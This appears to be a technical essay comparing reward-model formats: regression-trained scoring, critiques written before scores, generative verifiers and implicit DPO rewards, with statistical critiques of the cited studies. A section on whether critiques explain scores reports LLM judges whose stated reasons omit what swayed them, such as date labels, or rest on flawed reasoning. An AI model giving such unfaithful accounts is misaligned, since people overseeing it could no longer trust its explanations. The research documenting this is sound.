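Leibniz is a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues trained it with LoRA on about 1,800 examples, three times over, and tested it on 400 others. Where possible, they put all proposals for the same problem in the same set. Some examples contain deliberate fallacies, invented theorems or syntax errors.

They compared it with a generative model trained only with L_SFT, a value head trained with squared error, and two models that had no training on the task. To measure ranking accuracy, they had each model score a correct and a flawed proposal for the same proof state.

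| Model | Logic: squared error | Alignment: squared error | Correlation | Ranking accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, untrained on the task | 0.842 | 1.154 | 0.612 | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained on the task | 1.250 | 1.680 | 0.450 | 58.1% |
| Generative model, L_SFT only | 0.485 | 0.521 | 0.725 | 78.5% |
| Value head | 0.312 | 0.345 | 0.782 | 81.2% |
| Leibniz (EVA) | 0.334 | 0.368 | 0.824 | 84.6% |

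Leibniz has the best correlation and ranking accuracy, but the value head has the lowest squared error, probably because of the scale of its scores. If predictions have correlation r with the true ratings, their squared error is at least (1 − r²) times the variance of those ratings. If the reported correlations hold for the logic scores, the value head's error of 0.312 implies a variance of at most 0.312 / (1 − 0.782²), or 0.80. Stretching and shifting Leibniz's scores optimally would then reduce its error to at most 0.80 × (1 − 0.824²), or about 0.26, which is below the value head's. The developer would need separate rated examples to find that correction.

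GPT-4o's squared error of 0.842 is worse than that of always guessing the average rating, which by the same limit would be at most 0.80. Its correlation of 0.612 shows that it can tell better steps from worse ones, but its scores don't match the annotators' scale.

### Loss, reading method or critique?

The baselines don't show which part of EVA helped. Unlike the plain generative model, Leibniz was trained with an extra loss, and its score is the expected value instead of the written integer. Ji and colleagues could have separated the effects of these two changes by also computing the plain model's expected score, which needs no further training.

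Rounding alone adds about 0.08 to the average squared error, which could explain about half of the 0.15 gap for both logic and alignment. Reading the mean can help by more than this, because the most probable integer may not be the one closest to the mean. Both studies of RAFT included the missing comparison and found a further gain from the loss. So EVA's loss probably also helps, but these results can't show by how much.

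In the comparison with the value head, only Leibniz was trained on the experts' critiques and wrote its own before scoring. The value head's lower ranking accuracy may therefore reflect the missing critiques more than the output format. A fairer baseline would be a value head trained on the same critiques and applied after the model has written its own.

The ranking gap is also small for the amount of data. Ji and colleagues don't state the number of pairs, but 377 is a reasonable assumption because it would produce all five percentages. With 377 pairs, Leibniz would have ranked 319 correctly and the value head 306, a difference of 13. If each of the 400 test examples belonged to one pair, there would be only 200 pairs, and accuracy would move in steps of 0.5 points, which makes 72.4% impossible.

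The two models judged the same 377 pairs. If they had judged separate samples of that size, the standard error of the 3.4-point gap between them would be about 2.7 percentage points, and the gap would be well within chance. For shared pairs, a better test uses only those that exactly one model got right. The difference of 13 pairs passes the usual 5% threshold if there were no more than 43 of these, but there could have been up to 129. The 377 pairs came from 400 examples, so some examples must appear in more than one pair, which makes the result even less certain.

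EVA's lead over the plain generative model is firmer, at 6.1 points, or 23 pairs. But Ji and colleagues report only one result per model, and another training run with the same data could change any of these figures. They tested one small model in one field and left reinforcement learning with the reward to future work. EVA is a reasonable design with encouraging results, but they haven't yet shown that it beats a value head.

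### One mean, many distributions

Squared error on the mean doesn't determine how the probability should be distributed across the ratings. An expected score of 3.8 can come from 0.2 on "3" and 0.8 on "4", which looks like a sensible judgement, or from about 0.07 on "1" and 0.93 on "4". If the target is 3.8, L_EVA is zero in both cases.

Adding cross-entropy doesn't solve this, because the rounded label is "4". The cross-entropy is −log 0.8, or 0.22, for the first distribution and −log 0.93, or 0.07, for the second. The combined loss is therefore lower for the second, stranger distribution, which has the lowest cross-entropy of any distribution with a mean of 3.8. Moving probability from "4" to "1" lowers the mean three times as much as moving it to "3", so reaching 3.8 this way takes the least probability away from "4".

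Training may never produce such a distribution, because the gradient for "1" is proportional to its probability, which is usually tiny for a good response, and pretrained models tend to split probability between neighbouring numbers. But neither loss prevents it, and RAFT does change the shape of the distribution. Lukasik and colleagues found that the digit probabilities were on average more spread out after training, while the error fell.

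The shape of the distribution matters only if a developer uses the probabilities for something other than the expected score. A cautious score based on the first percentile would be 3 for the first distribution and 1 for the second. A model that samples its written score from the second distribution would write "1" about once in fifteen responses. If training doesn't constrain the spread, the spread can't be trusted as a measure of uncertainty.

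### Rounded labels and continuous ratings

The two losses in EVA also have different targets. When the distribution is 0.2 on "3" and 0.8 on "4", the expected score is 3.8 and the squared error is zero, so it has no gradient. Cross-entropy still pushes "3" down and "4" up, and alone would do so until the expected score was 4.0. The score that training settles on depends on the weight of each loss at the score token, which α only partly determines.

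The other part is how the program combines the cross-entropy of different tokens. PyTorch, a common machine learning library, averages it over all the tokens by default. If the critique and JSON have 300 tokens, the cross-entropy of one score token has a weight of 1/300. Each squared error has a weight of 1/6 (0.5 divided by the number of scores, three), which is 50 times as large. If the program summed the cross-entropy instead, that of the score token would have a weight of 1, six times that of a squared error.

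The table shows the expected score that gives the lowest combined loss when the rating is 3.8 and the text label is "4". For simplicity, the model's probability is divided between "3" and "4" only.

| How cross-entropy is combined | Weight of squared error relative to the score token's cross-entropy | Best expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added up | 1/6 | 4.00 |
| Averaged over 30 tokens | 5 | 3.91 |
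| Averaged over 300 tokens | 50 | 3.81 |
| Averaged over 3,000 tokens | 500 | 3.80 |

With the same α of 0.5, the decimals in the rating can have almost full effect or none. In the first row, the best choice is to put all the probability on "4", as if the annotator had given no decimal. Longer critiques shift the balance towards the squared error, so doubling their length in effect doubles α at the score token. Ji and colleagues report results for only one value of α. Song and Bahri didn't test such cases, and say it is unclear how training on text written before a number affects the prediction of that number.

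The conflict is smaller when ratings vary. Suppose the annotators' ratings for responses that the model can't tell apart are spread evenly from 3.3 to 4.3, with an average of 3.8. A fifth of the ratings round to 3 and the rest round to 4, so the rounded labels also average 3.8, and cross-entropy leads to the same expected score as squared error. The expected scores from the two losses differ most when the ratings are consistent and the model is good enough to predict them closely.

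A developer can remove the conflict by replacing the single correct token in the cross-entropy loss with target probabilities of 0.2 for "3" and 0.8 for "4". The loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly those probabilities, which have a mean of 3.8 and fall only on the two scores nearest to it. The model still usually writes "4" as its score.

Another option is the continuous ranked probability score, which Yan and colleagues use to train models that write longer numbers. For each point on the scale, it takes the model's probability that the rating is at or below that point and compares it with the truth, which is 0 below the actual rating and 1 from there upwards. The loss adds up the squared differences along the scale. With five score tokens and a rating of 3.8, any probability on "1", "2" or "5" only increases the loss. Between 3 and 4, if q is the probability of "3", the loss is

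0.8q² + 0.2(1 − q)²

This is lowest at q = 0.2. A single loss therefore gives the right mean and shape, and also accounts for distance. Ji and colleagues tested neither option, and both would need only a small change to their training code.

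## Does writing a critique first improve the score?

Leibniz may have beaten the value head because it wrote critiques, and there is good reason to expect critiques to help. A language model does a fixed amount of computation at each position, because every hidden state passes through the same number of layers. A value head has to produce its score within those layers, while a model that writes a critique can write down intermediate results and build on them. People can also read the critique to find a possible reason for the score.

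The drawback is that the score now depends on one sampled line of reasoning, which is why the score probabilities narrow after a critique.

### Averaging over critiques

Let P(c) be the probability that the model writes critique c about a response, and E(c) the expected score after that critique. The expected score over all critiques is

expected score = Σ P(c) × E(c)

There are far too many possible critiques to add up, so in practice a developer samples K of them and averages their expected scores:

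(E(c₁) + E(c₂) + … + E(c_K)) / K

The table gives an invented example for the egg answer, in which the model writes one of two kinds of critique.

| Critique | How often | Score probabilities | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Praises the advice | 70% | 0.9 on "4", 0.1 on "5" | 4.1 |
| Objects that it never mentions boiling water | 30% | 0.9 on "2", 0.1 on "3" | 2.1 |

The expected score over all critiques is 3.5. After either critique, the score looks almost certain, with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The variance over all critiques is the average variance after a critique plus the variance between the critiques' expected scores, or 0.09 + 0.84 = 0.93, which gives a standard deviation of 0.96. A developer who looks at only one critique therefore sees less than a tenth of the variance.

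The hidden disagreement can also change a ranking. If a rival answer gets 3.8 after every critique, its average is higher than the egg answer's, but a single critique puts the egg answer ahead 70% of the time. Sampling more critiques usually reveals the disagreement, since four critiques all lead to the same score only about a quarter of the time, and eight do so only 6% of the time. With 32 critiques, the average score has a standard error of 0.16.

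A developer can also train the model to write more consistent critiques. *ConsistRM* (2026) samples several critiques of the same input and rewards those closest in meaning to the others. This makes the scores more stable. In the egg example, where most critiques are positive, it would push the score from 3.5 towards 4.1, which is an improvement only if the majority is right.

### The trained Yes/No verifier

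The trained Yes/No verifier comes from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024). A verifier is a reward model that judges whether a solution is correct. In the direct form, the prompt ends with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the model learns through ordinary cross-entropy training to write "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after wrong ones. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "Yes".

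This direct form did about as well as a value head, or slightly better, so changing the format alone made little difference. That fits the algebra, since computing P(Yes) is nearly the same as applying a linear head that starts from pretrained weights.

In the other form, the model checks the solution step by step before it answers the same question. Training it requires example critiques, and a program could write correct ones for two string-manipulation tasks. For the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the critiques and kept only those that reached the right verdict. That filter is weak by itself, because a critique with bad reasoning still has an even chance of reaching the right verdict. They therefore also showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, which improved the trained verifier considerably.

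At test time, the verifier wrote 32 critiques of each solution, and the reward was the average probability of "Yes" across them. The paper calls this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from just two critiques beat using a single greedily decoded critique.

When a Gemma 2 verifier with 9 billion parameters chose the best of several Gemini solutions to each problem, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, trained only on grade-school problems, raised accuracy on the much harder MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%. Results on four sets of mathematics questions from the MMLU benchmark show that much of such a gain comes from having any verifier at all.

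| Questions | Single answer | Value head | 32 critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

The value head accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points in abstract algebra. The critiques add more on the harder subjects, but the college and abstract algebra sets have only 100 questions each, so the gains from critiques on those sets amount to three or four questions. The evidence is stronger on MATH, where the critique verifier matched the value head's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions, although it wrote 32 critiques of each.

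A written critique can catch an error that a value head misses. In one GSM8K problem, a customer buys Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. One solution treats $10 as the price of the pair before the discount, so it gets $8 instead of $16. The value head gave this solution a score of 0.999. The critique verifier calculated the price itself and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

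The verifier's score was less decisive for a MATH solution that simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The critique printed in the paper identifies the mistake and ends in "No", but the average score was 0.438. If the probability of "Yes" was close to 0 or 1 after each critique, 14 "Yes" verdicts out of 32 would give almost exactly that average. The printed critique alone doesn't show that the verifier was nearly evenly split.

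### Training the critique and the score together

Yes/No verdicts suit mathematics, but many reward models have to output a rating. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) combines critiques with RAFT. Its loss uses cross-entropy on the text and squared error on the expected score, the same form that Ji and colleagues later used for Leibniz.

The training has two stages:

1. Train the model on about 100,000 responses with critiques and ratings from 1 to 5, all written by GPT-4.
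2. Have that model write a new critique of every response, discard the scores it gives, and attach GPT-4's original ratings. Then train the original model again from the start on this new dataset.

The second stage is needed because the model has to score responses after its own critiques, not GPT-4's. On the training data, the first-stage model had a root mean squared error of 0.12 when it read GPT-4's critique and 0.63 when it read its own. GPT-4 wrote both the critiques and the ratings, so its critiques probably reveal the rating, and the model may also have memorised them. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 both with the critiques used in training and with newly written ones.

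The table shows the average correlation with the reference ratings on four test sets.

| Training | Critique? | Score | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | Expected | 0.247 | 0.551 |
| Cross-entropy | No | Written | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | Written | 0.557 | 0.574 |
| RAFT | No | Expected | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| *TRACT* | Yes | Expected | 0.650 | 0.675 |

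Writing a critique first improves RAFT's results by about 0.03 with both models. But RAFT without a critique beats ordinary training with a critique by 0.066 and 0.068 on the two models, so the loss and the way of reading the score matter more than the critique.

The 0.03 gain is also less certain than it looks. With Mistral, most of it comes from MT-Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.483 to 0.555. With Llama, most of it comes from Vicuna Bench, where the correlation rose from 0.541 to 0.650. Each of these sets has only 320 responses, so a correlation of about 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04. On the two larger sets, the critique made almost no difference.

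Where the training critiques come from matters more than whether there are any. Without the second stage, which trains on critiques from the first-stage model instead of GPT-4's, Mistral's correlation fell by 0.094 to 0.556, well below RAFT with no critique. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 200 critiques from each source out of 5, and its own averaged 4.78 while the first-stage model's averaged 4.50. Despite scoring slightly lower, the first-stage model's critiques made better training data because they resembled what the model would write in use.

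### Why the untrained model reached only 0.247

The poor result from using the expected score without training (0.247 in the first row) is mostly specific to Mistral. With Llama, the same method reached 0.551, close to the 0.567 that Llama reached after cross-entropy training without critiques.

A likely cause is formatting. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *REAL* that the same Mistral model didn't follow the answer-format instructions, and trained it for 100 steps before testing it. It then reached 0.512 with written scores and 0.521 with expected scores, both after a critique.

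Bad formatting especially harms *TRACT*'s version of the expected score, which, like RAFT's, doesn't rescale the score probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a good response would get 4.5 after rescaling, but the five digits have only 10% of the probability because the model is about to write a sentence instead of a score. The response then scores 0.45. A poor response that would get 2.0 after rescaling, with 60% of the probability on digits, scores 1.2 and ranks higher. In such cases, the score mainly measures how likely the model is to write a digit. Rescaling, or starting the model's answer with words that lead straight to the score, might have fixed much of this.

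### Bringing the regression loss into reinforcement learning

*TRACT* treats every critique from the first stage as a good example, even if it led to an inaccurate score. *REAL* samples several critiques from the model and reinforces those that lead to accurate scores.

For a critique c and a rating y, the main part of the loss is (E(c) − y)². Training should reduce its average over the critiques that the model writes, which is Σ P(c) × loss(c). The model's weights affect both factors, since they determine which critiques the model writes and which score follows each one. The product rule therefore gives two terms. Because the gradient of P(c) equals P(c) times the gradient of log P(c), the result is again an average over critiques:

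gradient = average of [loss(c) × ∇log P(c) + ∇loss(c)]

Here ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the term with log P(c) makes critiques with a high loss less likely. The other term corrects the score that follows the critique, not the choice of critique, and is the same update that *TRACT* makes. Ordinary reinforcement learning lacks this second term because its reward doesn't depend on the weights.

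The default setup samples 16 critiques per response and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. It also adds a cross-entropy term for the correct score token. The table shows average correlations on the same four test sets as before.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, with GPT-4's critiques | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
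| *TRACT* | 0.632 | 0.631 | not run |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the exact score | 0.641 | 0.632 | not run |
| *REAL* | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of the new reward and both gradient terms, but their tests suggest that most of it came from the new reward. With Mistral, removing the score-correcting term lowered the correlation only from 0.679 to 0.673. Keeping the squared-error reward but computing it from the model's most probable score instead of its expected score lowered the correlation to 0.634.

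Their explanation for this second result is convincing. If the rating is 5, most critiques from a well-trained model lead to a written "5", so they earn the same reward and the model can't learn which are better. The expected score, calculated from the token probabilities, might be 4.99 after one critique and 4.70 after another, so training can favor the first. The token probabilities are therefore useful here for training the critiques as well as for reading the score.

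These results can't show how much the critiques helped, because every trained model in the table writes one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call the first row RAFT, but their version includes GPT-4's critiques, and its result of 0.556 matches the one in *TRACT* for that setup. The closest comparison without critiques is the 0.623 for Mistral in *TRACT*. Much of the measured agreement is also with GPT-4, which wrote all the training ratings and many of the test ratings.

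### When more critiques stop helping

Averaging over several critiques barely improved these rating models. The correlation for *REAL* rose from 0.679 with one critique to 0.681 with four, and stayed there with ten. The correlation for *TRACT* was also flat, while a model trained with cross-entropy improved as it averaged more written scores.

The errors in *REAL* show roughly how much the score varies from one critique to another. Averaging over ten critiques lowered the root mean squared error from 0.968 to 0.964, so the mean squared error fell by about 0.0077. Averaging ten scores removes nine tenths of the variance between them, so that variance is about 0.0077 / 0.9, or 0.0086. The standard deviation is therefore only about 0.09 points, compared with 0.92 in the egg example. The model is typically wrong by nearly a point, but its error is almost the same whichever critique it writes.

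Mathematical verification is different because a critique either finds the mistake or misses it, which can move the score from one end of the scale to the other. Averaging the scores from several critiques helps most in such cases.

### Values that are hard to predict in one step

In reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how well an unfinished response will turn out. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that the critic should reason before it gives a score, because some of these predictions are impossible for any value head to compute, however large the model is.

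The argument uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. TC⁰ contains problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve, and P contains those that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input. A single pass through a transformer stays within TC⁰ under standard assumptions about its numerical precision. Some value functions are among the hardest problems in P, and most researchers believe that P is strictly larger than TC⁰, so a single pass probably can't compute them. Adding parameters doesn't help, because the pass still has a fixed number of layers. A transformer that writes enough intermediate steps can solve any problem in P.

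This applies to the hardest cases and inputs of unlimited length. It doesn't show that typical mathematics problems are too hard for a value head. Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that real critiques are much shorter than the theory requires.

Their experiments give it some support. They trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict how often Qwen3-8B-Base would finish a partly written solution correctly, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The value heads' error barely changed with model size, but it varied a lot between seeds. The generative critics, which reason and then write an integer from 0 to 10, had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the models grew.

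In one comparison on familiar problems, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared error was 0.067 for the value head and 0.053 for the generative critic. The generative critic wrote its score as an integer, but the resulting rounding to tenths adds only about 0.0008 to the error. Its advantage was clearer in ranking, where it picked the best of eight possible next segments 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the value head and 12.5% by chance. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for the policy trained with the value head.

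Reasoning ability alone wasn't enough. GPT-5 had a squared error of 0.129 when prompted for the same prediction, more than twice the 0.051 of the trained Qwen3-8B critic. GPT-5 may be much better at mathematics, but it wasn't trained to predict how often this particular small model makes mistakes.

This evidence applies only indirectly to reward models, because a critic has to predict the rest of a solution, while a reward model is given the whole solution. Still, checking a long calculation also takes many steps in sequence, and *Generative Verifiers* found the clearest benefit from writing a critique first on that kind of task.

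### When does a critique help?

The cleanest comparisons use models that can either reason at length or answer directly, so the same weights are tested both ways. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on choosing between two responses. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. In safety and knowledge it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases the researchers read, reasoning helped when the judge had to check something, was redundant when the better response was obvious, and did harm when the judge began to weigh considerations irrelevant to the question.

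*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that small Qwen3 judges were more accurate on RewardBench with reasoning switched on. Stronger judges seem to depend on it less. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), removing the explanation made most judges less consistent, but on the harder questions the best ones, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. (A judge can be consistently wrong, so this isn't a test of accuracy.)

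Prompted judges that rate one response at a time are the main exception. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected score, the mean of the judge's probability distribution over scores, was more accurate for these ratings without a critique. This held even on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which consist of mathematics and code. The table gives the expected score's accuracy on those questions.

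| Judge and task | With critique | Without critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, rating one response | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating one response | 70.2% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o, naming the better of two | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the better of two | 78.3% | 64.6% |

With the same questions and weights, writing a critique first lowered Llama's result by 11.7 points when it rated single responses and raised it by 13.7 points when it chose the better of two. Choosing between two responses requires comparing them, and the critique lets the model do that before it answers. When the model rates one response, a short critique may add too little checking to make up for the narrower spread of probability across scores.

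The conflict with *Reasoning Is Not Free* probably arises mostly because the judges' explanations were short. A critique is most likely to help when the response contains steps to check and the judge's training has rewarded critiques that lead to accurate scores. For a prompted judge that rates the tone of a condolence letter, the expected score without a critique is the better default.

### Does the critique explain the score?

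A critique written before the score can affect the score without explaining it correctly or completely. The best evidence of an effect comes from *TRACT*, where the first-stage model's error depended heavily on whether it was given GPT-4's critique or its own. Training can also weaken the connection between critique and score. Chiang and colleagues added a further stage of training with squared error alone, which rewarded only an accurate number. After that stage, one critique praised a response, included an unexplained "[5]", and ended with an overall score of 2.

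A judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' critiques with those that human annotators had written for the same pairs of responses. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to reason. In one example, the judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both accurate. The annotator had preferred it because the other contained historical errors.

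These percentages may be somewhat too high. A critique counts as flawed if its main points don't match the annotator's, so a judge can be marked down for giving a good reason that the annotator left out. The matching method agreed with careful human labels in 45 of 49 cases, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare in mathematics problems, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. A judge that picks between two responses can be right half the time by guessing, so reinforcement learning that rewards only the verdict also reinforces bad critiques. Wang, Wang and colleagues added a bonus for correct verdicts whose critiques matched the human annotator's main points. This also made the verdicts more accurate in both models they tested. Human critiques are expensive, so they trained a second reward model to predict the bonus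 for examples without one.

Critiques can also leave out what influenced the judge. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, labelled one response as from 1950 and the other as from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first response by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. On creative writing, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its reasons didn't mention the dates either. Two open models mentioned the dates more often on the factual questions. Qwen3-235B did so 57% of the time, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

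In that experiment, the judges output their choice before their reason, so the reason couldn't have affected the choice. The results show that explanations written afterwards can be misleading, but they are weaker evidence about critiques written first.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a stricter procedure. Their judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting passages from the source document. It can't edit the notes afterwards and must score the summaries from them alone. Misleading labels about who wrote each summary had much less influence this way than when the judge chose first and explained afterwards. A label could still affect which passages the judge quotes, so a developer who wants to know whether a particular critique matters has to edit it and see whether the score changes.

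## Which format holds up on unfamiliar responses?

A reward model mostly rates responses that its training data didn't contain. If it has learned that "yes" is a good answer to some question, it should also reward "sure". Razin and colleagues tested how well three formats handle such unfamiliar responses: a value head, the probability of "Yes" after a judging prompt, and the implicit reward. In each comparison, they started from the same language model and trained it on the same preference pairs. They also trained the value head and the implicit reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss, so these two differed only in the formula for the reward.

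### The implicit reward

The implicit reward of a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained language model would write the whole response, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a reference model, and β is a positive constant. The reference is normally the language model before training, so every reward starts at zero. If training doubles a response's probability, its reward rises to 0.69β.

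The formula comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry loss, so raising a response's reward also makes the model more likely to write it. The theory behind DPO adds a term that depends only on the prompt. *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes that this term doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

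Implicit reward models are convenient because every language model trained with DPO already is one. Three of the top five models on the first leaderboard of Ai2's *RewardBench* were implicit reward models. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward can be split into one reward per token. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) uses this to get feedback on the steps of a solution from labels on whole solutions, which cost less than labels on each step.

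### Why a synonym can lose reward

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training update on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response. To keep the mathematics simple, they held the backbone fixed and updated only the head or the output layer. For a value head, the result is

change in reward = η · g · h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the learning rate, g is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice, and each h is the hidden state at the end of a response. The new response gains reward if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Its tokens matter only through the hidden state. Pretrained hidden states reflect meaning, so "sure" can gain reward when the training pair contains only "yes" and "no".

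The implicit reward behaves differently. In an invented example with one-word responses, the annotator prefers "yes" to "no", and an update raises the logit for "yes" by 1 and lowers the logit for "no" by 1. The table uses β = 1.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| no | 0.20 | 0.04 | −1.55 |
| sure | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.55 |
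| nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.55 |

The probabilities have to sum to one, so when "yes" takes a larger share, "sure" loses reward even though it means the same thing. "Nope" loses exactly as much, so the model has learned nothing about whether "sure" or "nope" is better.

This happens because the two formats use hidden states from different positions. A value head uses the one after the response, which reflects the response's words. The implicit reward uses the one before each token. Before a one-word response, the model has processed only the prompt, so all four responses share the same hidden state. They differ only in their rows of the output layer, and the update doesn't change the rows for "sure" and "nope".

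With longer responses, the formula compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Each comparison multiplies the similarity of the hidden states by a weight between −2 and 2. The weight is positive when the new token matches a token in the chosen response. When the two tokens differ, the weight can be negative, and it tends to be negative if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms. So an update can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the chosen response, or raise the reward of a paraphrase of the rejected one.

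### The theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved a formal version of this. Their theorem assumes a fixed backbone, single-token training responses, a small enough learning rate, and training pairs that both formats can fit perfectly. The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appeared as a response in training.

Under these conditions, the implicit reward model's accuracy on the test pairs is exactly 0.5 at every point in training, however good the hidden states are, because the rewards of unseen tokens such as "sure" and "nope" stay tied and a tie counts as half. The value head eventually ranks correctly every test pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the direction that divides the chosen from the rejected hidden states in the training data by the widest margin. The value head can still fail if the pretrained model's hidden states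 don't represent "sure" as similar to "yes".

Real responses are much longer than those in the theorem and share most of their tokens with the training data, and real training usually updates the backbone as well. The theorem explains a mechanism, but experiments are needed to measure how much it matters in practice.

### Agreement in other words

The first of these experiments used 80 training prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses agree, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagree, as in "My judgement: no". Razin and colleagues trained four small language models, updating all their weights, then tested them on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

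The value heads and the models that used P(Yes) ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. The implicit reward models had perfect accuracy on the original wording but only about 2% on the paraphrases.

An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrase. A coincidence of wording may be part of the reason. In the training data, only rejected responses begin with "My", but both paraphrased agreements also begin with it. A model that scores each token could therefore penalise "My response would be certainly" for its first word. This would fit Razin and colleagues' explanation, but other paraphrases might then have given a less extreme result.

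### Chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each training run three times. One set trained them on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses. GPT-4.1 reworded the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. The table shows average accuracy, combining the value-head results with those for P(Yes), which appear in an appendix.

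| Test pairs | What changed | Value head | P(Yes) | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Nothing | 0.752 | 0.714 | 0.646 |
| Chat, paraphrased | Wording | 0.687 | 0.667 | 0.579 |
| Chat, in French | Wording | 0.645 | 0.660 | 0.616 |
| Chat, in Spanish | Wording | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.612 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | Subject | 0.513 | 0.497 | 0.737 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Subject | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.593 |
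| Code (RewardBench) | Subject | 0.754 | 0.786 | 0.830 |

When only the wording changed, the value head and P(Yes) were more accurate than the implicit reward, averaging 0.665 and 0.666 compared with 0.602. When the subject changed, the implicit reward was the most accurate, averaging 0.720 compared with 0.621 for the value head and 0.616 for P(Yes).

The value head is clearly better than the implicit reward on chat, but we can't conclude from these numbers that it is more robust to rewording. When the wording changed, its accuracy fell by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's fell by only 4.4, though the implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on ordinary test responses. Razin and colleagues argue that those ordinary responses already count as reworded, since they resemble the training responses in meaning but use different tokens. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory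 harder to test.

In the second set, the training data was 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. Here the gap is much larger.

| Test pairs | What changed | Value head | P(Yes) | Implicit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Nothing | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | Wording | 0.988 | 0.918 | 0.515 |
| Chat | Subject | 0.487 | 0.540 | 0.475 |
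| Chat, paraphrased | Subject | 0.467 | 0.530 | 0.433 |
| Chat, in French | Subject | 0.484 | 0.552 | 0.475 |
| Chat, in Spanish | Subject | 0.485 | 0.548 | 0.462 |
| Code (RewardBench) | Subject | 0.604 | 0.645 | 0.740 |

All three formats were almost perfect on familiar problems, but on RewardBench's math problems the implicit reward fell to chance while the value head reached 0.988. This is the study's best evidence for the theory outside the simple agreement test.

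The value head probably wasn't checking the mathematics, though. A small model that scores a solution in one pass, after training on 1,000 pairs, probably can't find mistakes reliably enough to be right in 98.8% of cases. It more likely picked up on a difference in style between correct and incorrect solutions. The implicit reward's results also suggest this. On the same mathematics pairs, it scored 0.737 after training on chat and only 0.515 after training on mathematics. So these tests may partly measure how each format carries over a preference for a certain style.

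The implicit reward's advantage on code appeared in both sets. Razin and colleagues do not identify the cause. One possibility is that the two programs in a pair differ in only a few tokens, which would also explain why all three formats gave them unusually similar rewards. A wrong token might then affect a reward that adds up token probabilities, even if it barely changes the final hidden state.

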